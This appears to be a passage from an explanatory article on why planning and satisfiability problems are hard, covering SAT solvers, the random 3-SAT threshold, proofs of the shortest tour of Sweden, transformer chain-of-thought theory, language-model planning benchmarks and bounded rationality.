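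2. It guesses that Cleo comes. The first condition now forces Dan to come and the second forces Eve to come, which violates the third.
3. It traces this contradiction back and finds that only the guesses about Ann and Cleo contributed to it. It adds a new condition, "Ann stays away or Cleo stays away".
4. It undoes every guess after the one about Ann. The new condition immediately forces Cleo to stay away.

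A solver that only reversed its latest guess might run into the same contradiction again for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of the other 20 guests.

*Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) explains that when a clause-learning solver shows that a problem has no solution, its work amounts to a proof in a simple logical system called resolution. The solver therefore can't finish quickly if every resolution proof is long. For example, 21 guests can't each have their own chair if there are only 20 chairs. A person sees this at once, and writing the problem as a formula takes only 420 variables, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the number of chairs.

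### Why are industrial formulas often easy?

One of several proposed explanations is that real-world instances have a structure that makes them easier to solve. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) reports that the variables in industrial formulas form clusters with few links between them, while those in random formulas don't. However, *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (Mull, Fremont and Seshia, 2016) proves that formulas with very clear clusters can still require exponentially long resolution proofs.

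In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how solving time grows on formulas from 766 hardware designs. Each formula encodes whether a circuit can reach a faulty state in a given number of steps, much as planning problems are translated into SAT. For each design, they increased the number of steps from 1 up to 100 and fitted a curve to the solving times.

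| Growth of solving time | Linear | Polynomial | Exponential | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With clause learning | 333 | 268 | 148 | 17 |
| Without clause learning | 169 | 272 | 236 | 89 |

Clause learning clearly helps, but the time still grew exponentially for about a fifth of the designs. The labels "linear" and "exponential" describe growth over a limited range of formula sizes, so the growth might change for larger formulas. Treewidth, clusters and the number of conditions per variable could not distinguish the linear designs from the exponential ones.

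Zhang and colleagues found a better explanation in how a solver works through a circuit. On the linear designs, the solver usually handled the steps in sequence and needed only a short summary of what the earlier steps implied. On most of the exponential designs they could analyze, the summaries grew exponentially. However, the team could compute summaries for only some of the designs, and finding short ones is itself NP-hard.

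The order in which a formula lists its conditions also affects how long a solver takes. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled formulas from the linear designs, which leaves their logical content essentially unchanged, the solver took more than eight times as long on average. A test on one version of a formula may therefore be a poor guide to how long the solver will take on another.

### Random formulas and the threshold near 4.27

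Now suppose a computer makes up the host's conditions. For each one it picks three guests at random and tosses a coin for each of them to choose between "comes" and "stays away". Every condition rules out one eighth of all guest lists, so with n guests and m conditions, the average number of suitable lists is

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

The average number of suitable lists falls towards zero once there are more than about 5.19 conditions per guest, so almost no instance above that ratio has a solution. But the shift from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable instances comes earlier, at about 4.27 conditions per guest. With 300 guests and 1,281 conditions, roughly half the instances have no suitable list, but the others have so many that the average is still about 10¹⁶.

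The hardest instances are near this threshold. When there are few conditions, many lists work, so a solver's guesses rarely rule out all of them, and when there are many conditions, a bad guess soon causes a contradiction. Near the threshold, the solver may make a long series of guesses before a contradiction shows that an early one was wrong. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026), a clause-learning solver made the most guesses on 75-variable formulas when the ratio was close to 4.26. The earlier example of 300 guests and 1,000 conditions has a ratio of only 3.3, so it would normally be easy if the conditions were random.

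Physicists had predicted a threshold of about 4.267 conditions per variable for large formulas. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) proves that almost all large formulas with 4.268 conditions per variable have no solution. OpenAI also proved in 2026 that the threshold settles at a fixed value as formulas grow, for any number of literals per condition. *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (2026) explains this result.

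A threshold alone doesn't make a problem hard. If each condition has only two literals, random formulas stop having solutions at one condition per variable, but a polynomial-time algorithm solves all of them. Singh and colleagues also report that the difficulty of industrial formulas is largely unrelated to the ratio of conditions to variables.

### Approximations with a guarantee

A van driver may not need the shortest round trip through all the stops. In 1976 Nicos Christofides published a polynomial-time method that finds a round trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, provided a direct trip between two stops is never longer than a detour.

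1. Find the shortest network of roads that connects all the places. It is shorter than the best tour, because removing one leg from that tour also leaves all the places connected.
2. Some places now have an odd number of roads. Join them in pairs with the shortest possible total length. If we visit only these places, in the order of the best tour, every second leg gives one possible pairing and the remaining legs give another. The shorter of these is at most half as long as the best tour.
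3. Every place now has an even number of roads, so the driver can travel each road once and return to the start. Skipping places already visited makes the trip no longer.

Researchers took decades to improve this guarantee, and the first improvement was only about 10⁻³⁶, according to *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026).

If detours can be cheaper than direct trips, no fast method can guarantee a price within a fixed factor of the cheapest unless P equals NP. Suppose a traveler wants to visit 100 airports once each and return home using only certain flights. Deciding whether such a trip exists is NP-complete. Give each of these flights a price of $1 and every other connection a price of $1 million. The cheapest round trip costs $100 if the traveler can use only the $1 flights, and at least $1,000,099 otherwise. A fast method that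 always came within a factor of 10,000 of the cheapest price could distinguish these cases. Raising the $1 million price rules out any larger factor.

### The shortest tour of Sweden

For the 24,978 places in Sweden mentioned earlier, Christofides's guarantee would allow a tour about 36,000 km longer than necessary. Programs without any guarantee did far better. The University of Waterloo's *Sweden Computation Log* lists a tour of 855,610 units found by the end of September 2001. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found one of 855,597 units, or about 72,500 km, which was about a kilometer shorter.

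To prove that no shorter tour existed, William Cook and his colleagues needed a lower bound, a length that no tour can be shorter than. They used linear programming, which allows a tour to use fractions of roads. The fractions at each place must add up to two, since a tour enters and leaves each place once. Suppose two villages are 10 km apart, and each has three houses that are 1 km from each other. The shortest solution that satisfies this rule is a separate triangle in each village, with a total length of 6 km, so the first lower bound is 6 km. Every real tour must also use at least two roads between the villages, and adding this rule raises the bound to 24 km. A tour of that length exists, so it must be the shortest.

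The Swedish computation added millions of such rules. When they no longer raised the bound enough, the program split the problem in two, for example into tours that use a certain road and tours that don't, and continued with each part. The bound developed as follows:

| Stage | Lower bound | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|
| First set of rules | 855,391 | 206 units, about 17 km |
| June 2003 | 855,528 | 69 units, about 6 km |
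| May 2004 | 855,597 | none |

The last search involved 167,263 subproblems. Raising the lower bound by the final two units, about 170 meters of road, took about eight of the proof's 85 processor-years. The University of Waterloo team would not have attempted this stage if it had not already had Helsgaun's tour.

The bound from June 2003 would have been more than enough for someone planning a trip. It also shows why a program should report a lower bound along with its answer, as Eurasia Review recommends. Without one, the user can't tell a tour that is 6 km too long from one that is 6,000 km too long.

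The number of stops on a tour is a poor guide to how long it takes to prove that the tour is the shortest possible. The proof for 49,687 British pubs took about 250 processor-years. In 2025, the same group and Helsgaun used a more careful search for 81,998 South Korean bars, and that proof took about 44 processor-years. In the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, the researchers ask whether they were just lucky with this instance, but they can't run enough trials to find out.

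### Who chooses the instances?

A program that is fast on typical instances may be too slow on instances that an attacker chooses. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed this in 2003 with hash tables, which spread entries over many slots so that a program can find each one quickly. An attacker can choose entries that all end up in the same slot, which forces the program to search through them one by one. Adding 100,000 such entries takes about five billion comparisons instead of roughly 100,000. Crosby and Wallach used this method to overload a network security program with less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides.

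Cryptography depends on people being able to make hard instances deliberately. A random 600-digit number is unsuitable, because half of all numbers are divisible by 2. But a computer can quickly choose two 300-digit primes and multiply them, and no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time. The person who made the instance knows its solution and can use it as a secret key.

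Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't guarantee that hard instances can be found efficiently. In 1995, Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world, Heuristica, where NP-complete problems have hard instances but these take too long to find. Adversaries with limited computing power would struggle to find problems that agents there couldn't solve. Encryption that relies on hard instances wouldn't be secure there, so cryptographers assume that we don't live in Heuristica.

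Instances can also become harder without an adversary. A hospital with plenty of spare nurses can draw up a rota easily. If it cuts costs until it has only just enough nurses, the problem moves towards the border between possible and impossible, where random 3-SAT is hardest. Real rotas aren't random formulas, though, so they may behave differently. Training can also lead to harder instances. An agent learns little from tasks that it always or never solves, so developers often select tasks that it solves some of the time, which means selecting harder ones as the agent improves.

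### How hard are real planning problems?

There is little systematic evidence about the instances that come up in real planning and scheduling. Singh and colleagues list planning among the sources of large formulas that SAT solvers handle routinely, but we can't infer from this how many other formulas the solvers fail to solve. The planners that Corrêa and colleagues tested solved every lift task and fewer than half of the Sokoban tasks. Those were test problems, however, and such results don't show how quickly the difficulty grows with size.

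A better test would take problems from one workplace, make them gradually larger and measure the solving time, as Zhang and colleagues did for circuits. They note that researchers have rarely done this for any kind of industrial formula. Their results also suggest that extrapolating from one workplace to another would be risky, because the growth in solving time ranged from linear to exponential even among circuits from the same collection with no obvious difference in their descriptions.

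Organizations also adapt their problems to what they can solve. A dispatcher may leave gaps between deliveries, and a factory may keep a spare machine, partly because tighter schedules are hard to work out. Planning software that has always worked well in such a factory might therefore work poorly if the factory sold the spare machine.

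## How well do language-model agents handle these problems?

Planners and SAT solvers run search methods that people designed, whereas a language model writes a plan as text, using whatever skills it learned in training. Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output one more token. A program adds this token to the text and runs the network again.

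### What one pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is. Each layer processes all the tokens at once, so a single pass does many computations in parallel but only a few steps in sequence.

Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups and a text lists which cups someone swaps. The obvious way to find the ball is to follow the swaps one at a time. A network can take fewer steps by combining neighboring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about ten rounds for 1,000 swaps, but longer lists need more rounds, and the network has a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that no transformer can do all tasks of this type in one pass unless two classes of circuits that most theorists think are different are equal. A similar limit applies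 to deciding whether a map of one-way streets contains a route between two places.

These limits concern whether a model can handle inputs of every length, so a large model may still manage 1,000 swaps. The limits are also conditional, because nobody has proved that the circuits used to describe a single pass cannot solve every problem in P, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

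### What written steps add

A model can get around the limit by writing down the ball's position after every swap. Each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap, which a single pass can handle. Such intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the power of a transformer depends on its length:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
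|---|---|
| none | only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| about log n | at most slightly more |
| about n | any task that means tracking a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| polynomially many | exactly the problems in P |

To prove the last line, they showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the simple computer with a strip of cells from the planning section. Each written step records the symbol the machine writes and the direction in which its head moves. The transformer has no strip to look at, so it works out the content of the current cell from its own text, as Kolaitis and Sengupta describe:

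1. Add up all the moves so far to find where the head is.
2. Find the most recent step at which the head was in the same place.
3. Read off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

A transformer therefore needs about t written steps to imitate a machine that runs for t steps. Conversely, if a transformer writes t steps, an ordinary computer can imitate it in roughly t² + n² time, because each new token may depend on all the earlier ones.

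More steps always help with some problems. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that transformers with n^2.1 steps can solve problems that transformers with n² steps can't. The same holds for any other power of at least 1 and any increase in it, however small. The proof is by contradiction. If n² and n^2.1 steps were equally powerful, padding the input with meaningless symbols would show that n^2.1 and n^2.2 steps were too, and so on up to n¹⁸. But the time hierarchy theorem implies that n¹⁸ steps are more powerful than n². Unlike the limit on a single pass, this result doesn't rest on a conjecture.

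Writing more steps doesn't make the four tasks less hard. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, note that no chain of thought of polynomial length can solve an NP-hard problem in general unless P equals NP. By the same argument, no transformer can solve all STRIPS planning tasks in polynomially many steps unless P equals PSPACE, and none can solve chess on an n × n board in polynomially many steps even if P equals PSPACE. The same limits apply when the model can run programs, as long as the total computing time stays polynomial.

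The theory describes what a transformer could do with ideal weights, under simplifying assumptions about its attention and numerical precision. It doesn't show that training finds those weights, and actual models may do worse than it allows. For instance, a transformer could in theory decide in one pass whether a string contains more ones than zeros. Tomlinson and colleagues used a different theoretical model, which limits how much information can reach each new token, and proved that the number of written steps this task needs in that model is proportional to the string's length. In their experiments, the length of GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task and two others grew roughly in proportion to the input, and cutting the reasoning short led to many more errors. With this growth, doubling the input takes about four times as much computing, because each token attends to all earlier ones.

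### From PlanBench to new planning tasks

For several years, researchers argued that language models couldn't plan. Much of their evidence came from PlanBench, a set of tests that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer, yet GPT-4 solved only about a third of them in 2023. It solved under 5% when the testers replaced the names of actions and objects with unrelated ones.

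Corrêa and colleagues, whose tests of classical planners appear in an earlier section, gave the same 360 new tasks to language models, which could not have seen them in training. Each model received the two PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, but no tools. A program called VAL then followed every plan step by step and rejected any with an impossible action or a missed goal. The team also ran a scrambled version in which random strings replaced all the names. This makes no difference to a classical planner. Each domain has 45 tasks:

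| Domain | Best planner overall (Scorpion Maidu) | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 12 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 38 | 33 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 10 | 3 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 28 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 38 | 45 | 44 |
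| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 152 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of these tasks. GPT-4.1 solved 20, but none of the scrambled ones. Researchers therefore had good reason at the time to claim that language models can't plan, but that claim is now out of date.

The models did best where a simple routine solves every task. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor to some loose nuts, and each spanner can tighten only one nut. Picking up every spanner along the way solves the task. But a planner that ignores deleted facts produces misleading estimates, because it counts one spanner as enough for all the nuts. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the simple routine of putting every block on the table first.

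Both models did poorly in Sokoban and Rovers. This is unsurprising in Sokoban, since the general problem is PSPACE-complete. But finding some plan in Rovers takes only polynomial time, and Gemini still solved only about half as many tasks as the planner, so a domain's complexity class is a poor guide to how well a language model will do.

Memory of these domains can't explain most of Gemini's success. Its written reasoning on the scrambled tasks shows that it often identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone. It never identified the other four domains, but in those four it solved only seven fewer tasks with scrambled names than with the original ones.

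The models needed far more computing power than the planners, which ran on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1, another model in the study, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run. The study also accepted any valid plan, however long. Corrêa and colleagues think classical planners still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan.

Other test results were less favorable. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports that four models failed most tasks, even though the plans were only 2 to 30 actions long. They usually failed because they ignored preconditions, and they rarely noticed when a task was impossible. More elaborate prompts and agent designs cost up to 20 to 30 times as much but did not improve the average success rate, which seemed to depend mainly on the underlying model. One model's results may therefore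 be a poor guide to another's.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a study that newspapers took as evidence that reasoning models break down on complex problems. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose size they could vary:

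- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one;
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to change sides;
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there;
- Blocks World, another name for Blocksworld.

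Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the success rate of both fell to zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models started to write less, although they were far from their output limit. When the prompt contained a correct method for Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same size.

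Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, raised two main objections. First, a tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves of about ten tokens each, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13, and the study had included larger towers. Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the study had marked models wrong on puzzles that cannot be solved. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the tower puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were only a few trials.

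Shojaee and colleagues then removed the towers with more than 12 disks and the impossible crossings, and replied that the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the token limit. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. Most models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both explanations with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves of Tower of Hanoi at a time, which removed the problem of long outputs, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. On River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. The model had no trouble with 100 pairs and a boat that held four, and did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. So the token limit does not explain the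 failures on Tower of Hanoi, while the worst results on River Crossing came largely from a mistake in the original test.

### Long plans and hard plans

Tower of Hanoi, like the plan with fifty lights, has long solutions but requires no search. A solver can move the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat has a much shorter solution, but most attempts end in a forbidden combination of passengers.

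Checking each step can make a long plan reliable if each step is easy. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a language model produced a single move. The system discarded answers that showed signs of error, such as a wrong format, and counted each remaining answer as a vote. It repeated the call until one move led every other by a set number of votes.

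This method won't help much if the right step is hard to choose. In Sokoban, a push may look reasonable and still make the puzzle unsolvable fifty moves later. If most calls choose that push, voting selects it.

Blocks World has moderately long solutions, and its difficulty depends on whether the task is to find any solution or the shortest one. Lawsen pointed out that the Apple prompt asked for the fewest moves, which is NP-hard to find, but the researchers' program accepted any valid solution. A model that followed the prompt was therefore attempting a harder problem than the one it was graded on.

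### Adding a solver

Instead of planning by itself, a model can translate the user's request into PDDL and hand it to a classical planner. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, and Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, built agents that write such a description, try it out and correct it. The table compares them with models that plan alone:

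| Test | Model | Alone | With a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sets of PlanBench tasks | GPT-5.4 | 28% | 98% |
| The same tasks | Gemini 3 Flash | 98% | 98% |
| Trip planning | GPT-5.4 | 5% | 3% |
| 106 problems in four domains | open-weight models | up to 75% | 90% |

The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on PlanBench, but Gemini 3 Flash had no room to improve. The planner didn't help with trip planning, which involves fitting several cities and the available flights into a fixed number of days. La Malfa and colleagues think this is because the task mainly requires satisfying constraints rather than finding a long sequence of actions. Their scores also depend on another language model, which judged whether each plan was correct.

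A planner can even let a much weaker model outperform stronger ones. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write PDDL. With a planner, it succeeded on 87% of PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks with misleading names, compared with 6% for GPT-5.2 and 61% for Claude 4.6 without a planner. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the planner did the searching for the small model.

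The planner's guarantee covers only the description it receives. If the model leaves out a road between two towns, the planner may report that no plan exists, and the agent can look for the mistake. Omitting a precondition is more dangerous. Laule and colleagues describe a robot that sorts rings on pegs. If the description doesn't mention that a ring can't move with another on top of it, the planner will return a plan that fits the description but that the robot can't carry out. To catch such errors, their agent has a second model compare the finished plan with the original request.

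### Adding a checker

A model can also propose a plan and let a program check it. If the check fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* strongly recommends at least blocking actions whose preconditions aren't met, because proposing such actions was the most common mistake.

Such a check can't replace looking ahead. Pushing a box into a corner is a legal move in Sokoban, so a checker that examines one action at a time will allow it, even when it makes the puzzle unsolvable. A checker that follows the whole plan will reject that plan, but after a hundred rejected plans the user still doesn't know whether the task has a solution.

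*LeanPlan* (2026) uses the proof checker Lean to guarantee shortest plans, which the models in the Corrêa study couldn't do. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes a heuristic for a whole domain and a proof that the heuristic never overestimates the remaining distance. If Lean verifies the proof, any plan that A* search finds with the heuristic is optimal. The model produced a verified heuristic for all thirteen domains. On 900 tasks from ten competition domains, the resulting planner found optimal plans for 281, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. On 270 tasks from three unpublished domains, it solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51. More than two thirds of the tasks remained unsolved, so optimal planning is still hard on large tasks even with better heuristics.

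### Causal questions

There is less evidence on causal reasoning. In 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues published CLadder, a set of about 10,000 yes-or-no questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals. Each question includes the probabilities needed to answer it. GPT-4 answered 62% correctly, or 70% when prompted to work out the causal graph and the right formula first, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

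These scores are old, and the survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) finds that research has mostly tested whether models understand causal statements in a text, with still few tests of interventions and counterfactuals. It also recommends grading more than the final answer. In the hospital example, a model could correctly answer that the drug helps by assuming that it works like most drugs, without correcting for the severity of the cases. Changing the numbers so that the drug does harm would expose this, much as scrambling the names does in planning tests.

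A good test would also include questions that the data can't answer, such as whether the hospital's patient would have recovered with the drug. A model that confidently gives a percentage in answer to such a question is wrong, even if its arithmetic is correct.

### Games against an opponent

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GTBench, a 2024 test of strategic reasoning in which models played ten games, including Connect Four, a small version of poker and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models of that time did badly in games without chance or hidden information, but were competitive in games of chance. Asking them to write out their reasoning did not always help.

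In October 2026, *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* tested 12 frontier models on endgames in xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In each position, a search program had found a win for the model's side, and the model had to deliver checkmate against a chess engine. Across 8,568 attempts, the models often chose the right first move and then failed to win. Counting only the best of each model's three tries also made the models look more reliable than they were. So did letting a model simulate the rest of the game, because it could generate weaker replies than the engine played.

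As in the Go problem, a winning strategy must include a good response to every reply by the opponent, so a test of only the best first move leaves most of the strategy unchecked.

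## What is rational for an agent that cannot compute the best action?

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has a simple rule, which is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. A result's utility is how good it is for the agent, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible results. The rule ignores the time needed to apply it. As the previous sections showed, finding the best action is often intractable, and an agent that always insisted on finding it might never act.

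Russell and Subramanian (1995) give the example of tournament chess in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and it would lose when its clock ran out. A perfectly rational player would find the best move in time, which no program on a real computer can do. Researchers have therefore looked for standards of rationality that a real agent could meet.

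### Stopping at a good-enough option

The economist Herbert Simon suggested that agents look for an option that is good enough and stop when they find one, a strategy he later called satisficing. In Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), someone selling a house regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. An offer of $25,000 is better than one of $16,000, but the seller may have no chance to choose between them, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next.

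A seller who knew enough could calculate the lowest offer worth accepting. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, all prices from $10,000 to $20,000 are equally likely, and the seller has to take the last offer after rejecting the first two.

1. The offer on day 3 is worth $15,000 on average, so on day 2 the seller should accept anything above $15,000.
2. Half the offers on day 2 are above $15,000, and these average $17,500. Waiting for day 2 is therefore worth (17,500 + 15,000) / 2 = $16,250, so on day 1 the seller should accept anything above that.

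This calculation requires the probabilities of all future offers, which sellers rarely know. Simon thinks sellers instead start with a high price, watch what buyers offer and adjust the price. In general, people raise their standards when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they are not.

Satisficing can save a lot of work. In the middle of a chess game, the next 16 moves can go in about 10²⁴ different ways. Simon looked only for a move that led to a clearly won position, and in two test positions he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

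Satisficing saves computation only if good-enough options are easy to find. They are in Blocksworld, where only the shortest plans are hard to find. In Sokoban and 3-SAT, finding any solution is hard, and lowering one's standards may not help, because a Sokoban plan that gets nine boxes out of ten onto their targets may be worthless. Satisficing also doesn't specify how good an option must be for the agent to stop searching, when further search would use time or other resources.

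### Thinking as an action with a price

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished in 1952 between rationality that ignores the cost of thinking and rationality that includes it. In the 1980s, several researchers turned this idea into a rule for deciding when to stop. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, defined the expected value of computation, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar measure for game-playing programs. If the cost of thinking can simply be subtracted, the value of a computation c is

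VOC(c) = E[ max over actions a of U(a | result of c) ] − max over actions a of U(a) − cost(c)

U(a) is the expected utility of action a given what the agent has worked out so far, and E is the average over the possible results of computation c. The agent carries out a computation if its value is positive, and acts when no computation has a positive value.

Suppose a program is choosing a route for an ambulance, and every second of computing delays departure by a second. The bridge route takes 300 seconds. The tunnel takes either 290 or 330 seconds, with equal probability, and one second of computing would determine which. If the program skips that computation, it should choose the bridge, because the tunnel takes 310 seconds on average. Doing the computation lets the ambulance use the tunnel whenever it is faster, which reduces the average journey to 295 seconds. The computation saves five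 seconds of travel on average and delays departure by one, so its value is four seconds.

Now suppose the tunnel turns out to take 290 seconds. The program could spend another second checking a route past the market, which has a 1% chance of taking 280 seconds and otherwise takes longer than the tunnel. Checking would save 0.1 seconds of driving on average but delay the ambulance by one second, so its net value is −0.9 seconds. The ambulance should leave, even though the program hasn't ruled out a faster route.

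A computation that can't change the agent's choice has no benefit. Horvitz and colleagues applied this to an intensive-care patient who suddenly has trouble breathing. A ventilator is the better choice if the probability of respiratory failure is above a certain threshold. Their program typically halved the range of possible values for this probability every 36 seconds on a computer of the time. After 72 seconds, the range might run from 50% to 75%. If the threshold is 40%, the program can then recommend the ventilator without computing the exact probability, which might take much longer.

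Urgency can also change which method is best. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013; first appeared in 1987) compares a method whose answer improves quickly at first with one whose answer is more precise in the long run. If a patient's condition worsens rapidly, the first method becomes the better choice.

The formula above can make an agent stop computing too early because it assumes that the agent will act right after the computation. Suppose the ambulance could also use back streets with two narrow sections, each of which is clear with probability 1/2. This route takes 270 seconds if both are clear, 350 if one is and 430 if neither is. By the formula, checking one section is not worthwhile, because even if it is clear, the route still takes 310 seconds on average, which is longer than the bridge. But if the agent also checks the second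 section whenever the first is clear, it has a one-in-four chance of saving 30 seconds. This saves 7.5 seconds on average, and the checks take only 1.5 seconds on average.

A better rule therefore has to consider whole sequences of computations. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes thinking as a Markov decision process in which the states are the agent's beliefs and the actions are computations. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) proved in *Selecting Computations* that, under the best policy for such a process, the utility an agent gives up by thinking is on average no more than the utility it would gain from perfect information. It may give up more on a particular occasion, because a series of inconclusive results can keep making one more computation worthwhile.

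### How long should an agent think about thinking?

Working out the value of a computation also takes time. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) studies agents that have to choose at every step between improving their plan and acting on it. Choosing optimally is at most polynomially harder than running the planning program to the end. But the method in the proof doesn't save any planning, because it starts by running the program to the end to see what each further step would achieve. The agent would also have to decide how much time to spend on this choice, then how much to spend on that decision, and so on without end.

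Choosing what to think about can be hard even when an agent knows exactly what its thinking will achieve. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) gives the example of a newspaper company that has a few hours each night to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours of computing, the company does best to spend three on the first city and two on the second, but with six hours it does best to spend them all on the third. An algorithm may need a long time before it saves anything, so the company has to choose which routes to work on at all, much as a hiker chooses what to fit into a knapsack.

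Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete. It can be solved in polynomial time if each further hour on a city saves no more than the one before. The problem can be even harder when the results of thinking are uncertain. For example, choosing a limited number of tests to determine the state of the world is PSPACE-hard.

In practice, agents have to stop the regress with a rule that takes little computation. Lin used programs that treat each step of thinking as the last but check again after every step. They worked well in simulations where there was much to gain from good timing of the thinking. A chess program might simply use a fortieth of its remaining time on each move. Such a rule won't be optimal for every move, so we have to judge it by how well the program plays overall.

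### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian proposed a standard of this kind, called bounded optimality. It applies to the agent's whole program instead of to single actions or single periods of thought. The definitions of the old and new standards differ only in what the agent's designer may choose from:

Perfect rationality: the f that maximizes V(f, E), among all functions f from observations to actions

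Bounded optimality: the l that maximizes V(l, M, E), among all programs l that run on machine M

E is a class of environments, and V is the average utility the agent achieves in them. Running slowly lowers a program's V, and so does any time it spends deciding how long to think. Some program always meets the new standard, because a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs.

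A letter-sorting machine, for example, has to read each address before the next letter arrives, at a random time within ten seconds. It can use a quick method, which takes one second and is right 60% of the time, or a slow one, which takes six seconds and is right 90% of the time. If neither has finished when the next letter arrives, the current letter goes into a reject bin.

| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
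|---|---|
| Quick method only | 0.9 × 60% = 54% |
| Slow method only | 0.4 × 90% = 36% |
| Quick method, then slow method | 0.6 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 63% |

The third program is the best of these, but it doesn't do best on every letter. If the next letter arrives after 6.5 seconds, the slow method alone would have been right 90% of the time, while the third program has only the quick method's answer. So a bounded-optimal agent can make choices that look poor individually. In Russell and Subramanian's simulation, the best sequence of methods did about 7% better than the best single method with the same computing power.

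For simple programs like these, an algorithm can find the best sequence quickly. In general, though, finding the best program can be as hard as finding the best action. Suppose the environment is a single dinner problem with 300 guests, and the machine has just enough memory and time to print a stored list. If a suitable guest list exists, the best program is one that prints it, so finding that program means solving the dinner problem. However, the search happens before the agent starts work, and a good program may be useful many times.

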